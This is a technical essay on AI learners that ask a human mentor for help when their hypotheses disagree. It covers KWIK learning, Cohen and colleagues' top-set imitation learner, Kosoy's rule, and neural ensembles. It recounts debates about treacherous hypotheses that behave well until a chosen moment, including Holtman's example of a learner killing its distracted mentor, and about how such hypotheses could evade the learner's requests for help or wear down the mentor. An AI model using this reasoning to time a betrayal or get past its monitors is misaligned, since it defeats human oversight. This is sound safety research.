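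*Active learning for opaque predictors*, a post on controlling AI systems through predictions of human behavior, considers a predictor that answers many questions a day, of which people have time to check only a few. The predictor assigns 50 percent probability to the intended model of the world and 50 percent to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation. The two hypotheses might differ in only a few situations, which whoever runs the simulation has chosen for their strategic value. Checking one of those situations would rule out the simulation hypothesis, but checking any other question would leave both probabilities at 50 percent. If the hypotheses differed on one question in 10,000 and people checked one question a day at random, they would need about 27 years on average to reach a useful one. The post discusses how to find such questions sooner, possibly by making them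 up before they arise, which a trigger that receives only the current input cannot do.

### The alarm at step T

Late-diverging hypotheses can still cause deference when they diverge. At step $T$, a KWIK learner that still holds both $h$ and $h^*$ asks for a label, which removes $h$, whatever its weight, before the learner has made a mistake. Michael Cohen pointed out in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that one request is enough to interrupt a treacherous hypothesis, even if it has $n$ times the posterior weight of the correct one.

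The other triggers are less dependable at step $T$. If $h^*$ has little weight, both members of a committee of two will probably be $h$, and the learner will act on the wrong answer. A trigger based on an ensemble's variance can also fail to fire when only one network in ten is correct. If that network outputs 0 and the other nine output 1, the ensemble's action is the mean, 0.9.

The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues handles this case better, because it takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its top set assigns to it. Suppose that at step $T$ the late-diverging hypothesis assigns a harmful action a probability of 0.3 and a safe one 0.7, while the correct hypothesis assigns the safe action a probability of 1. The learner then takes the harmful action with probability 0, takes the safe one with probability 0.7, and asks the human with the remaining probability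 of 0.3. This holds however much weight the wrong hypothesis has, as long as the top set still contains the correct one. But a single label no longer removes the wrong hypothesis. Each time the human takes the safe action, the odds of the wrong hypothesis fall only to 0.7 times their previous value, so reducing them a hundredfold takes 13 such labels.

### A thousand hypotheses that diverge together or in turn

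How often a learner asks for help depends heavily on when its hypotheses diverge. For example, two classes might each contain 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, one of which is correct. In the first class, all 999 wrong hypotheses agree with the correct one until step 1,000, where they all give the same wrong answer. In the second, each wrong hypothesis errs at only one step, a different one for each, from step 1 to step 999. The enumeration algorithm behaves as follows.

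| | All diverge at step 1,000 | One diverges at each of steps 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in steps 1 to 999 | 0 | 999 |
| Requests at step 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong hypotheses removed per request | 999 | 1 |
| Weight of the correct hypothesis after step 500 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| After step 990 | 0.1% | 10% |
| After step 999 | 0.1% | 100% |
| After step 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Both runs stay within the limit of $|H| - 1 = 999$ requests, and neither contains a mistake. But the number of requests is a poor guide to how much the learner has left to learn. After 999 steps, the learner that asked at every step has eliminated every wrong hypothesis, while the learner that never asked still holds all of them.

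A committee of two has the opposite difficulty. With the second class, each wrong hypothesis has only about a thousandth of the weight at the step where it errs. The committee makes about two requests in all and has about a 0.1 percent chance of ever acting on a wrong answer. With the first class, it reaches step 1,000 and gives the wrong answer with 99.8 percent probability. Testing a committee on errors that come one at a time would therefore be misleading about how it handles errors that come together.

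A learner can't safely reduce its requests for help by ignoring any hypothesis that disagrees with all the others. Paul Christiano gave a counterexample in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, with $N$ decisions and $N$ hypotheses, one of them correct. On one decision, which the learner can't identify beforehand, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. On each of the other decisions, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees and the rest are right. Each time, the learner sees one hypothesis against all the others and can't tell whether that one is correct, so it has to keep asking until the wrong hypotheses are gone. Cohen replied that the decisions are not perfectly symmetrical, since earlier labels will have removed some of the wrong hypotheses, but agreed with the conclusion.

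Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer requests but makes an extra assumption, that the dangerous hypotheses have a combined prior probability of at most $\epsilon$ and the correct one has a prior of at least $\delta$. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior below $\delta$. When there are two possible answers, it acts if the remaining hypotheses all agree, or if those behind one answer outweigh the rest by more than $\epsilon$. In the second case, the dangerous hypotheses could not have changed which answer had more weight. Otherwise it asks. At first, each request removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one hypothesis, for a total of roughly $\log_2(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ requests. With 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, of which at most 10 are dangerous, that comes to about 17 requests instead of 999. The advantage disappears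 if the dangerous hypotheses have a large combined prior compared with the correct one. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that $\epsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would require far too many requests to be practical.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when hypotheses that model an agent with its own goals would diverge. Cohen expected many of them to diverge at similar times, because a wrong action achieves more at some moments than at others. One label would then remove many of them. Christiano answered that a competent agent would avoid moments when the learner was almost certain to ask. He argued that if there are a billion such hypotheses and the mentor can answer a billion requests, the learner should expect to lose at least as much as it would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery. Cohen replied that spreading divergences over time would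 help the treacherous hypotheses as a group by using up the mentor's time, but that no individual hypothesis would gain by being among those caught. Neither argument is a proof, and Cohen conceded that similar timing might be hard to formalize except as an assumption.

### When an alarm at step T is enough

In KWIK learning, a request for help at step $T$ is enough. The late-diverging hypothesis gives correct answers before $T$, so an earlier request would waste the mentor's time. Its first wrong answer would come at $T$, which is exactly when the learner asks. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for enumeration covers late-diverging hypotheses along with all the others. But the KWIK model assumes several conditions that a working system has to secure.

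1. **The correct hypothesis is in the class, and the learner still compares it.** If the class in which all 999 wrong hypotheses diverge together lacked its one correct member, the learner would find unanimous agreement at step 1,000 and act on the wrong answer. The same would happen if the learner compared only a top set and the correct hypothesis had dropped out of it.

2. **The difference shows in the output that the trigger compares.** Suppose two hypotheses about the July discount give the same price but charge the discount to different accounts. A trigger that compares prices will not react. A difference that stays below the threshold goes unnoticed in the same way. The source of an action can matter too. A comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, which an attacker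 might exploit.

3. **The mentor can still answer, and asking is safe.** In KWIK learning the label arrives before anything else happens. In the version of EnsembleDAgger that *CubeDAgger* describes, the expert supplies an action at every time step, which avoids the delay of a human decision but keeps the expert on duty throughout. A mentor who has had no request for 999 steps may no longer be paying attention. Divergence on a fixed date also affects every copy of a learner at once, so 10,000 shops with the same pricing program would all need an answer on the morning of July 1. Christiano raised a similar worry about many well-behaved AI systems all stopping to wait at the same moment. Kosoy's proposal assumes that asking never makes safe behavior unsafe, an assumption that Kosoy said people should question. The discussion of *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*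 considers questions that are themselves unsafe to put to a human.

4. **Nothing irreversible has already happened.** KWIK learning judges each answer separately, so a series of answers can all count as correct and still lead to a situation in which the mentor has no good answer left. A self-driving car that returns control to the driver a tenth of a second before a collision has asked for help, but too late for the driver to do anything.

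## Keeping the correct hypothesis in the comparison

Disagreement protects a learner at the divergence step only if the correct hypothesis is among those being compared. Suppose the person who set up the shop's pricing program listed many possible sizes for the members' discount but never considered that the discount might end. By June, the only hypothesis left is a permanent 10 percent discount. When the discount ends on July 1, the program still takes 10 percent off and doesn't ask for help, because no other hypothesis is left to compare. Since it gets labels only when it asks for them, it never receives the price the cashier would have charged, and it can repeat the mistake for years.

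A mistake is easier to discover when the remaining hypotheses disagree. If one predicted a 10 percent discount and the other 15 percent, the program would ask the cashier, whose answer of no discount would refute both. The version space would then be empty, which proves that the correct hypothesis was never in the class, so the program could hand all further sales to the cashier. When the hypotheses all make the same wrong prediction, the program doesn't ask, so it doesn't discover the mistake. Asking about a random 2 percent of sales would expose the error after about 50 wrong prices on average.

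The correct hypothesis may be missing from the comparison because nobody put it in the class, or because it is in the class but outside the smaller group that the learner compares.

### When no hypothesis is exactly right

A learner can use a class that is only approximately right if it knows how large the best hypothesis's errors can be. Suppose a program predicts delivery costs, and its best hypothesis is always within \$1 of the true cost. The ordinary enumeration algorithm would delete that hypothesis at its first small error. A more tolerant version keeps every hypothesis that has never missed a label by more than \$1, and asks only when the surviving answers are more than \$2 apart. Two such answers can't both be within \$1 of the label, so each request removes at least one hypothesis, and the limit of $|H| - 1$ requests still holds. When the program doesn't ask, it uses the midpoint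 between the highest and lowest surviving answers, which is within \$1 of the best hypothesis's answer and therefore within \$2 of the true cost.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied KWIK learning without assuming that the learner can represent its environment exactly. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. But they found that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard model, even on simple problems.

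Tolerating small errors does little to help with late divergence. If the delivery company doubles its rates in July and no hypothesis allows for this, all of them will be far off at once, and they may still agree with each other. The assumption that one of them is always within \$1 was true all spring, and nothing in the spring data would show that it was about to fail.

A designer can also make the class so large that it is likely to contain the correct hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues suggest using every linear-time program that predicts the mentor's actions, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. But they acknowledge that assuming realizability is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They find it plausible that the learner will give certain bad events a low probability if the best approximation in the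 class does, but they don't prove this.

With a class this large, the learner can't wait for all the hypotheses to agree. For any history and any next action, some program fits the history and predicts that action, so a learner that asked whenever two surviving programs disagreed would ask forever. The learner therefore has to ignore some hypotheses, and one of those could be correct.

### The top set and the lowest probability

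Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner uses a fixed rule to decide which hypotheses to ignore. Each hypothesis $h$ gives a probability $P(a \mid x_t, h)$ that the mentor would take action $a$, where $x_t$ is the whole history so far. The mentor may act partly at random. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It computes the posterior weight of every hypothesis from the actions that the mentor chose:

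$$w_t(h) \propto w(h) \prod_{k < t,\ \text{asked at } k} P(a_k \mid x_k, h).$$

2. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable, $h_1, h_2, \dots$, and puts $h_n$ in the top set if

$$w_t(h_n) \geq \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} w_t(h_m).$$

3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives:

$$p_t(a) = \min_{h \in \text{top set}} P(a \mid x_t, h).$$

4. It takes each action $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$. With the remaining probability, $q_t = 1 - \sum_a p_t(a)$, it asks the mentor to choose.

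$\alpha$ sets how improbable a hypothesis must be before the learner ignores it. Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The fourth has 1 percent of the total weight, so it is in the top set if $\alpha$ is 0.01 but not if $\alpha$ is 0.05. The third has about 9 percent of the combined weight of the first three, so it is in the top set either way. The top set never has more than $1/\alpha$ members, because the $n$th heaviest hypothesis can have at most $1/n$ of the combined weight of the $n$ heaviest.

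Taking the minimum gives every member of the top set a veto over actions but no power to propose one. (The idea came from an earlier reinforcement learner by Cohen and Hutter that plans pessimistically.)

A wrong hypothesis can still influence choices among actions that the mentor might take. Suppose the mentor chooses A and B with equal probability, and a wrong hypothesis in the top set gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. The learner takes A on its own with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.5, and it asks for help with probability 0.2. When it asks, the mentor picks each action half the time. Overall, A happens with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, so the wrong hypothesis has moved 0.1 of probability from A to B. Michael Cohen described this in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as the best a treacherous hypothesis could do if it expected any open betrayal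 to cause a request.

While the correct hypothesis is in the top set, this influence can make an action at most $1 + q_t$ times as likely as it would have been with the mentor in charge. This is because $p_t(a)$ is no higher than the mentor's own probability of $a$, and the mentor's choices after a request add $q_t$ times that probability. In the example, the probability rises by the full factor of 1.2, from 0.5 to 0.6. A single step can at most double the probability of any action, but the factors multiply over a sequence. Twenty steps with $q_t = 0.1$ could make a particular sequence of actions up to 6.7 times as likely.

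### How often it asks, and whether it keeps the truth

Write $w$ for the prior weight of the correct hypothesis $h^*$, and $|A|$ for the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits how much the learner asks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} q_t^3\right] \leq \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of $q_t$, which does not limit the total number of requests. If $q_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes would never exceed about 2.6, but the learner would never stop asking. It would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million, so requests would become rarer. The theorem does rule out a learner that asks with a probability of, say, 1 percent at every step.

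Theorem 2 covers the danger that the learner will ignore the correct hypothesis:

$$\Pr\big(h^* \text{ is in the top set at every step}\big) \geq 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

If $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w$, the correct hypothesis has at least a 99.9 percent chance of staying in the top set forever. This guarantee therefore holds no matter how late another hypothesis diverges from the correct one.

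The theorem follows from the fact that the inverse of the posterior weight of $h^*$, $1/w_t(h^*)$, never rises on average when the labels come from the correct hypothesis. For example, suppose $h^*$ and one rival have equal weights, so the inverse is 2. The correct hypothesis gives action A a probability of 0.5, and the rival gives it 0.9. If the mentor takes A, the weight of $h^*$ falls to 0.36 and the inverse rises to 2.8. If the mentor takes B, the weight rises to 0.83 and the inverse falls to 1.2. Each happens half the time, so the average is still 2.

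The inverse behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with \$1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding \$100, whichever bets they choose and however long they play. The inverse starts at $1/w$, and $h^*$ can't leave the top set until the inverse exceeds $1/\alpha$. That requires growth by a factor of more than $w/\alpha$, so the chance that it ever happens is at most $\alpha/w$. This bound holds however the learner decides when to ask, because choosing when to bet gives a gambler no advantage in a fair game.

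Three further theorems depend on the correct hypothesis staying in the top set. Theorem 3 states that the learner's own action probabilities converge to the mentor's. Theorem 4 states that the difference between what happens under the learner and under the mentor, measured by KL divergence, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Theorem 5 states that events that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge stay unlikely with the learner in charge. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the mentor or the learner chose it.

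Theorem 5 gives a weak guarantee in practice. With the settings of the toy experiment described below, its formula gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about $10^{-2.7 \times 10^{19}}$. In the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano asked for a much stronger guarantee, that the probability of catastrophe be only slightly higher than the mentor's. Cohen thought the learner could achieve this but had not proved it, and was 75 percent confident that the weakness was in the method of proof and not in the algorithm.

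### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on their toy example of the travel agent. With three clients and four restaurant features, there are 12 unknown probabilities. Each can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ hypotheses. At each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise nothing happens. A client quits if their recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single restaurant that lacks one.

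With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the learner ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients need about 12,300 recommendations in a run of this length, so the human handled only about 4 percent of them.

At first, the top set contains all 531,441 hypotheses, so any recommendation that leaves out a feature gets a probability of 0 from some hypothesis under which the client always wants that feature. The only recommendation the learner can make by itself is one with all four features, and the lowest probability any hypothesis gives it is $(1/3)^4$, or about 1 percent. The learner therefore asks about the first recommendation about 99 percent of the time.

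The learner is still cautious after 1,000 steps. In the run that Cohen and colleagues describe in detail, it had received 44 labels for the second client by then. Its leading hypothesis gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22, while a rival hypothesis gave it 0.11. The odds against the rival were about 4 million to 1, but with $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$ the rival was still in the top set, so the learner used 0.11. The same calculation for every combination shows that the learner would still have asked about this client 63 percent of the time.

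In this experiment, Theorem 2 guarantees that the chance of ever losing the correct hypothesis is less than 1 in 188 million. Theorem 1 is not useful here because it only limits the sum of $q_t^3$ to about $2 \times 10^{50}$, and the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even if the learner asks every time. The theorem therefore does not explain the small number of requests observed.

The experiment tests learning from a random mentor more than late divergence. Two hypotheses about the same client begin to differ at that client's first request, which comes after about 16 steps on average for the rarer clients. None of the half million hypotheses matches the travel agent for 30,000 steps and then diverges.

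### Ten billion policies that turn together

Koen Holtman's example of the human with the hammer tests late divergence. Every wrong hypothesis predicts the right actions until the human is distracted, and then they all predict killing the human. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Holtman specified $10^{10}$ hypotheses with equal prior weights, exactly one of them correct, to find out whether the learner would handle this case.

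Before the turn, all the hypotheses fit the data equally well, so their weights stay equal. The hypothesis in place $n$ then has $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$, so the top set contains $1/\alpha$ hypotheses, rounded down. If $\alpha$ is $10^{-4}$, the learner compares only 10,000 of the ten billion. The learner breaks ties arbitrarily, so the correct hypothesis has about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. When the human is distracted, the 10,000 hypotheses will almost certainly agree on killing the human, and the learner will do so without asking.

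If $\alpha$ is $10^{-10}$ or less, the top set contains every hypothesis. The correct one assigns the killing probability 0, and the others assign the safe action probability 0. Every action's minimum probability across the set is then 0, so the learner always asks. The human's answer rules out all the wrong hypotheses at once. Holtman first offered the example as a counterexample, but after working through this case accepted that the method stops the turn when $\alpha$ is small enough.

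The table compares several values of $\alpha$ for this example, with two possible actions and ties broken at random.

| $\alpha$ | Hypotheses compared | Chance that the correct one is included | Theorem 2's guarantee | Theorem 1's limit on the sum of $q_t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^4$ | 1 in a million | none | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^9$ | 1 in 10 | none | $5 \times 10^{38}$ |
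| $10^{-10}$ | all $10^{10}$ | certain | none | $5 \times 10^{41}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | all $10^{10}$ | certain | 99% | $5 \times 10^{47}$ |
| $10^{-14}$ | all $10^{10}$ | certain | 99.99% | $5 \times 10^{53}$ |

Each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ makes the upper bound on the chance of losing the correct hypothesis ten times smaller, but raises the limit on asking a thousandfold. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-12}$, the learner could ask with certainty at up to $5 \times 10^{47}$ steps under Theorem 1. At one step per second, that is about $10^{30}$ times the age of the universe. In Holtman's example, the learner asks only once, but the theorem has to cover every class of hypotheses, including classes whose hypotheses diverge one at a time. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha^{-3}$ can be improved.

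Choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of $w$, the prior weight of the correct hypothesis, which nobody has identified. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but can offer no general guidance on estimating $w$. An operator who wants fewer requests for help will be tempted to choose a larger $\alpha$. Holtman pointed out that with a larger $\alpha$, the prior would have to favor the correct hypothesis over the treacherous ones, and that a preference for short programs doesn't ensure this, because many reward functions have shorter descriptions than the human's own.

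Holtman also considered what the learner would do after killing its human mentor. The wrong hypotheses have different goals and now predict different actions, so the learner asks for help. The dead mentor does nothing, and the learner treats this inaction as the label. These labels remove every hypothesis that predicts any other action, until the learner also does nothing. It now imitates its mentor perfectly, so convergence alone is no evidence that the learner was safe.

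### Waiting until the truth drops out

In Holtman's example, the turn happens when the human is distracted. In Evan Hubinger's example, a group of deceptive hypotheses each have more prior weight than the correct one, and the turn happens only after the learner stops consulting the correct hypothesis.

Cohen replied that the inverse of the correct hypothesis's posterior weight doesn't rise in expectation, so it was unclear how the group could push that hypothesis out of the comparison. The hypothesis is never pushed out if $\alpha$ is low enough, but it is pushed out quickly if $\alpha$ is too high.

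A numerical example with a mentor who never acts at random shows why. Suppose the correct hypothesis has 0.1 percent of the prior weight, 99 deceptive hypotheses have 0.5 percent each, and 100 ordinary wrong hypotheses share the remaining 50.4 percent equally. The correct hypothesis ranks last. As the mentor's labels remove the ordinary wrong hypotheses, the deceptive group's combined share rises from 49.5 percent to 99.8 percent. But the correct hypothesis's share also doubles, to 0.2 percent, because every label that fits the deceptive hypotheses also fits the correct one.

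Disagreeing with the correct hypothesis later rather than sooner doesn't help the deceptive hypotheses when $\alpha$ is 0.001 or 0.0015. At 0.001, the correct hypothesis is in the top set from the beginning and never leaves it, so a disagreement would prompt a request for help however late it came. At 0.0015, the correct hypothesis is missing at first and joins later, so the best time for the deceptive hypotheses to disagree with it would be immediately.

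When the mentor acts partly at random, the correct hypothesis can by chance lose weight to a rival that gave higher probabilities to the mentor's recent actions. Theorem 2 limits the chance that this ever removes the correct hypothesis from the top set. The learner also keeps track of hypotheses outside the top set, so later labels could bring the correct one back. But if the hypotheses still in the top set all give the same action a probability of 1, the learner won't ask for help, so it will get no labels and the correct hypothesis will stay out.

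### The price of comparing everything

An $\alpha$ small enough to keep the correct hypothesis in the top set also admits many wrong ones, and each may lead to a request. In Christiano's case with $N$ decisions and $N$ hypotheses, the number of requests grows in proportion to $1/w$. For an ordinary Bayesian predictor that averages over all its hypotheses, the limit on total error grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. If $w$ is $10^{-10}$, then $1/w$ is ten billion, while its base-2 logarithm is about 33.

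Christiano guessed that $w$ would be below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a human, which would make any number of requests proportional to $1/w$ impractically large. The limit in Theorem 1 grows even faster as $w$ shrinks. If $\alpha$ is always a fixed fraction of $w$, the limit grows roughly as $1/w^4$, so halving $w$ makes it about 16 times larger.

Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would disappear quickly. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph from the discussion itself, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the correct one would have predicted some other text. As long as each observation eliminates at least half of those that remain, the number of labels needed is close to the logarithm of $1/w$. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest having the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period, then treating the resulting posterior as a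 new prior.

Such a period can't remove hypotheses that diverge only after it ends. Christiano argued that the rapid progress must therefore stop if there are any treacherous hypotheses, since a competent one would make almost no errors during training. Cohen was not convinced that it would stop, but estimated the outcome if it did. Only hypotheses that could predict the mentor correctly would remain, and the weight of the correct one would be roughly its prior weight divided by the combined prior weight of the treacherous ones. The number of requests would then depend on this ratio, which could be far more favorable than $w$.

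The same ratio appears in Vanessa Kosoy's limit of roughly $\log_2(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ requests. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest combined prior that the dangerous hypotheses can have, and $\delta$ is the smallest prior that the correct hypothesis can have. The learner has discarded every hypothesis with a prior below $\delta$, so once the remaining hypotheses have a combined weight close to $\epsilon$, there can be at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ of them.

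The number $\delta$ creates the same risk as $\alpha$. If the designer sets it above the true prior of the correct hypothesis, the learner discards that hypothesis before the first step, and no label can restore it. In Holtman's example, nearly all the prior weight is on dangerous hypotheses, so $\epsilon$ is almost 1. No answer can then outweigh another by more than $\epsilon$, so Kosoy's learner, like the enumeration algorithm, acts only when all its hypotheses agree.

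Kosoy's rule reduces requests for help partly by ignoring harmless disagreement. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01, hypotheses with a total weight of 0.60 approve a payment, and the rest, including the correct one, refuse it. The difference in weight is 0.20, so the learner wrongly approves the payment without asking. Kosoy assumes that a predictor made up only of harmless hypotheses is safe even when it makes mistakes. Another comment in the discussion called a similar assumption cheating, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

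Christiano accepted that the rule settles how many requests the learner makes when the mentor never acts at random. For a random mentor, he expected a number closer to $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$, which would be about 100 requests if $\epsilon/\delta$ is 10 and about a million if it is 1,000.

Many requests also create a danger that none of the formulas include. Cohen imagined a case in which some treacherous hypotheses wait while others turn first, and the operators quietly raise $\alpha$ after the billionth request. The guarantee in Theorem 2 depends on $\alpha$, so this change would weaken the guarantee even though the operators had received no evidence that the remaining hypotheses were safe.

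### How large the ratio is

Christiano and Cohen disagreed about the size of $\epsilon/\delta$ because they disagreed about whether treacherous programs are shorter than honest ones. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a program that is 100 bits shorter has $2^{100}$ times the weight. Christiano thought a 100-bit difference would be unsurprising between models a trillion bits long. A mentor answering a billion requests per second would take about 40 trillion years to answer $2^{100}$ requests.

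Cohen's best guess was that the honest program is the shorter of the two. A treacherous program has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to act differently. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that predicts the human honestly.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. If a detailed simulation of a human is long but compressible, the shortest way to predict the human may be a program that derives the simulation. That program might be an agent with its own goals. Cohen would then need to show that the agent's reasoning can be separated from its goals and used alone, which Christiano considered the difficult part of the whole problem. Christiano added that if Cohen was right, the learner could simply use the shortest program and would not need to compare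 hypotheses. Cohen agreed, and described the work on asking for help as preparation in case he was wrong.

Christiano noted that if the shortest treacherous program were 100 bits shorter than the correct one, adding up to 100 meaningless bits to it would give around $2^{100}$ different treacherous programs, none longer than the correct one. These copies would all turn at the same step, so a single label would remove them. But $\alpha$ would have to be below about $2^{-100}$ to keep the correct hypothesis in the top set alongside them. If the extra bits instead specified different times to turn, the learner might need a separate request for each time.

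Kosoy at first argued that the ratio could not be a serious problem. Under the dangerous hypotheses, the learner's observations come from a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it. Kosoy reasoned that if such a hypothesis gave a much shorter description of the evidence, people should conclude that they probably live in a simulation, and would have bigger worries than AI. Kosoy later withdrew the argument because a hypothesis about the world must also specify where in it the learner's observations occur, which can take many bits. The simulation hypothesis can specify this in fewer bits, because a simulator would choose to imitate exactly the situations where influencing the learner matters most.

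Kosoy suggested removing this advantage with a prior that favors short programs for the laws of the world, but favors easily computed rules for locating the learner's observations, even if those rules take a long time to describe. The true hypothesis could then locate the observations without every bit of the description lowering its prior probability. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless, because attackers from a world that the prior wrongly favored would tend to share the prior's bias and target worlds like their own. They did not reach agreement, and neither estimated the ratio using actual learning systems.

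Christiano also argued that running $\epsilon/\delta$ hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for every decision. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy expected that efficient algorithms could consider several plausible hypotheses, and suggested, among other possibilities, training a population of networks from different random starting points.

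## Why ensembles of neural networks can agree and all be wrong

Vanessa Kosoy suggests training a population of networks from different random starting points. This ensemble would take the place of the Bayesian learner's top set. Such networks may well be able to represent the correct hypothesis, but the ensemble will catch a late-diverging hypothesis at step $T$ only if the few networks actually trained disagree at that step.

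### Independent draws

An ensemble is least likely to agree on a wrong answer when each member is an independent draw from the posterior. Suppose that at step $T$, hypotheses with a combined posterior weight of $p$ give the correct answer and all the rest give the same wrong one. The chance that all $M$ members are wrong is then $(1-p)^M$. When that happens, they agree, and the learner acts without asking for help.

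| Weight of the correct side | 5 members all wrong | 100 members all wrong | Members needed to bring the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost never | 7 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 4,603 |

For small $p$, the last column is about $4.6/p$, so if the correct hypotheses had a millionth of the weight, the ensemble would need 4.6 million networks. Waiting for more labels does not help either, because once only the correct hypotheses and the late-diverging ones are left, no label before $T$ changes $p$.

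An ensemble also differs from a committee after $T$. Query by committee draws new members for every input. With five members and a $p$ of 1 percent, it has about a 5 percent chance of asking each time, so it would give about 20 wrong answers on average before its first request. An ensemble keeps the same members, so if all of them are wrong about July sales, they will stay wrong until someone retrains them.

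If the learner asks for help when the variance of the networks' outputs passes a threshold, adding networks can make it less likely to ask. Suppose each network outputs 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.1. If one of five networks disagrees with the rest, the variance is 0.16, so the learner asks. If one of 100 disagrees, the variance is about 0.01, and 12 would have to disagree to pass the threshold. With a $p$ of 1 percent, the ensemble of five asks about 5 percent of the time and the ensemble of 100 asks less than once in a billion times.

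A larger ensemble therefore helps only if the learner asks for help when even one network disagrees, which makes it sensitive to each network's own mistakes. If each of 459 networks erred independently on one ordinary input in a thousand, at least one would disagree with the others on 37 percent of ordinary inputs.

### Networks that settle on the same answer

The networks in a real ensemble are not independent samples. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger accepted that random starting points were progress but thought that networks trained in the same basic way would probably behave very similarly. He pointed to evidence that large networks differ little between training runs, and that the differences shrink as the networks get larger.

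Suppose the correct side has half the weight, so each member has an even chance of being wrong. Ten independent members would all be wrong about once in a thousand times. If there is instead an even chance that training leads every member to the same hypothesis, the chance that all ten are wrong rises to about 25 percent, and it would still be about 25 percent with a million members.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, studied when two networks end up in the same "basin", meaning that the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of the data. With small learning rates or large training batches, the copies could still end up in the same basin. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes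 more often than networks from different basins, which is a reason to use different random starting weights.

Networks with different starting points may still learn the same rule, because they tend to learn the simplest features first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training as a greedy process that does not undo those early choices. In the tank example, every network in the ensemble might learn brightness. A preference for simple rules helps if the correct rule is "all emeralds are green" and the late-diverging one is "all emeralds are grue", but it hurts in the shop example, where the correct rule has an end date and the simpler rule is that the discount is permanent.

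Ensembles can still be useful. The same paper calls ordinary ensembles with random starting points a surprisingly strong baseline, and finds that ensembles of small models do better than single larger ones on unfamiliar data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar conditions, gives the usual reason for treating disagreement as a sign of such conditions, which is that networks trained on the same data often differ more where those data are sparse. But a sale on July 1 differs from a sale on June 30 only in its date, so networks that have learned to ignore the date will not disagree more about the July sale.

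The number of members in an ensemble is also a poor measure of its variety. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compared sets of "heads", which are small output stages attached to one shared network. Five heads built to differ gave a better measure of the model's uncertainty than fifteen identical ones.

### The part of an error that disagreement leaves out

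Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out exactly which errors disagreement can reveal. Their ensembles consist of models that score the quality of a text, but the algebra applies to any networks with numerical outputs. In the simplest version, the error of network $j$ is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is a part common to all the networks and $u_j$ is that network's own part. If these parts are independent and average to zero, then

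$$\text{variance of the ensemble's mean error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M},$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

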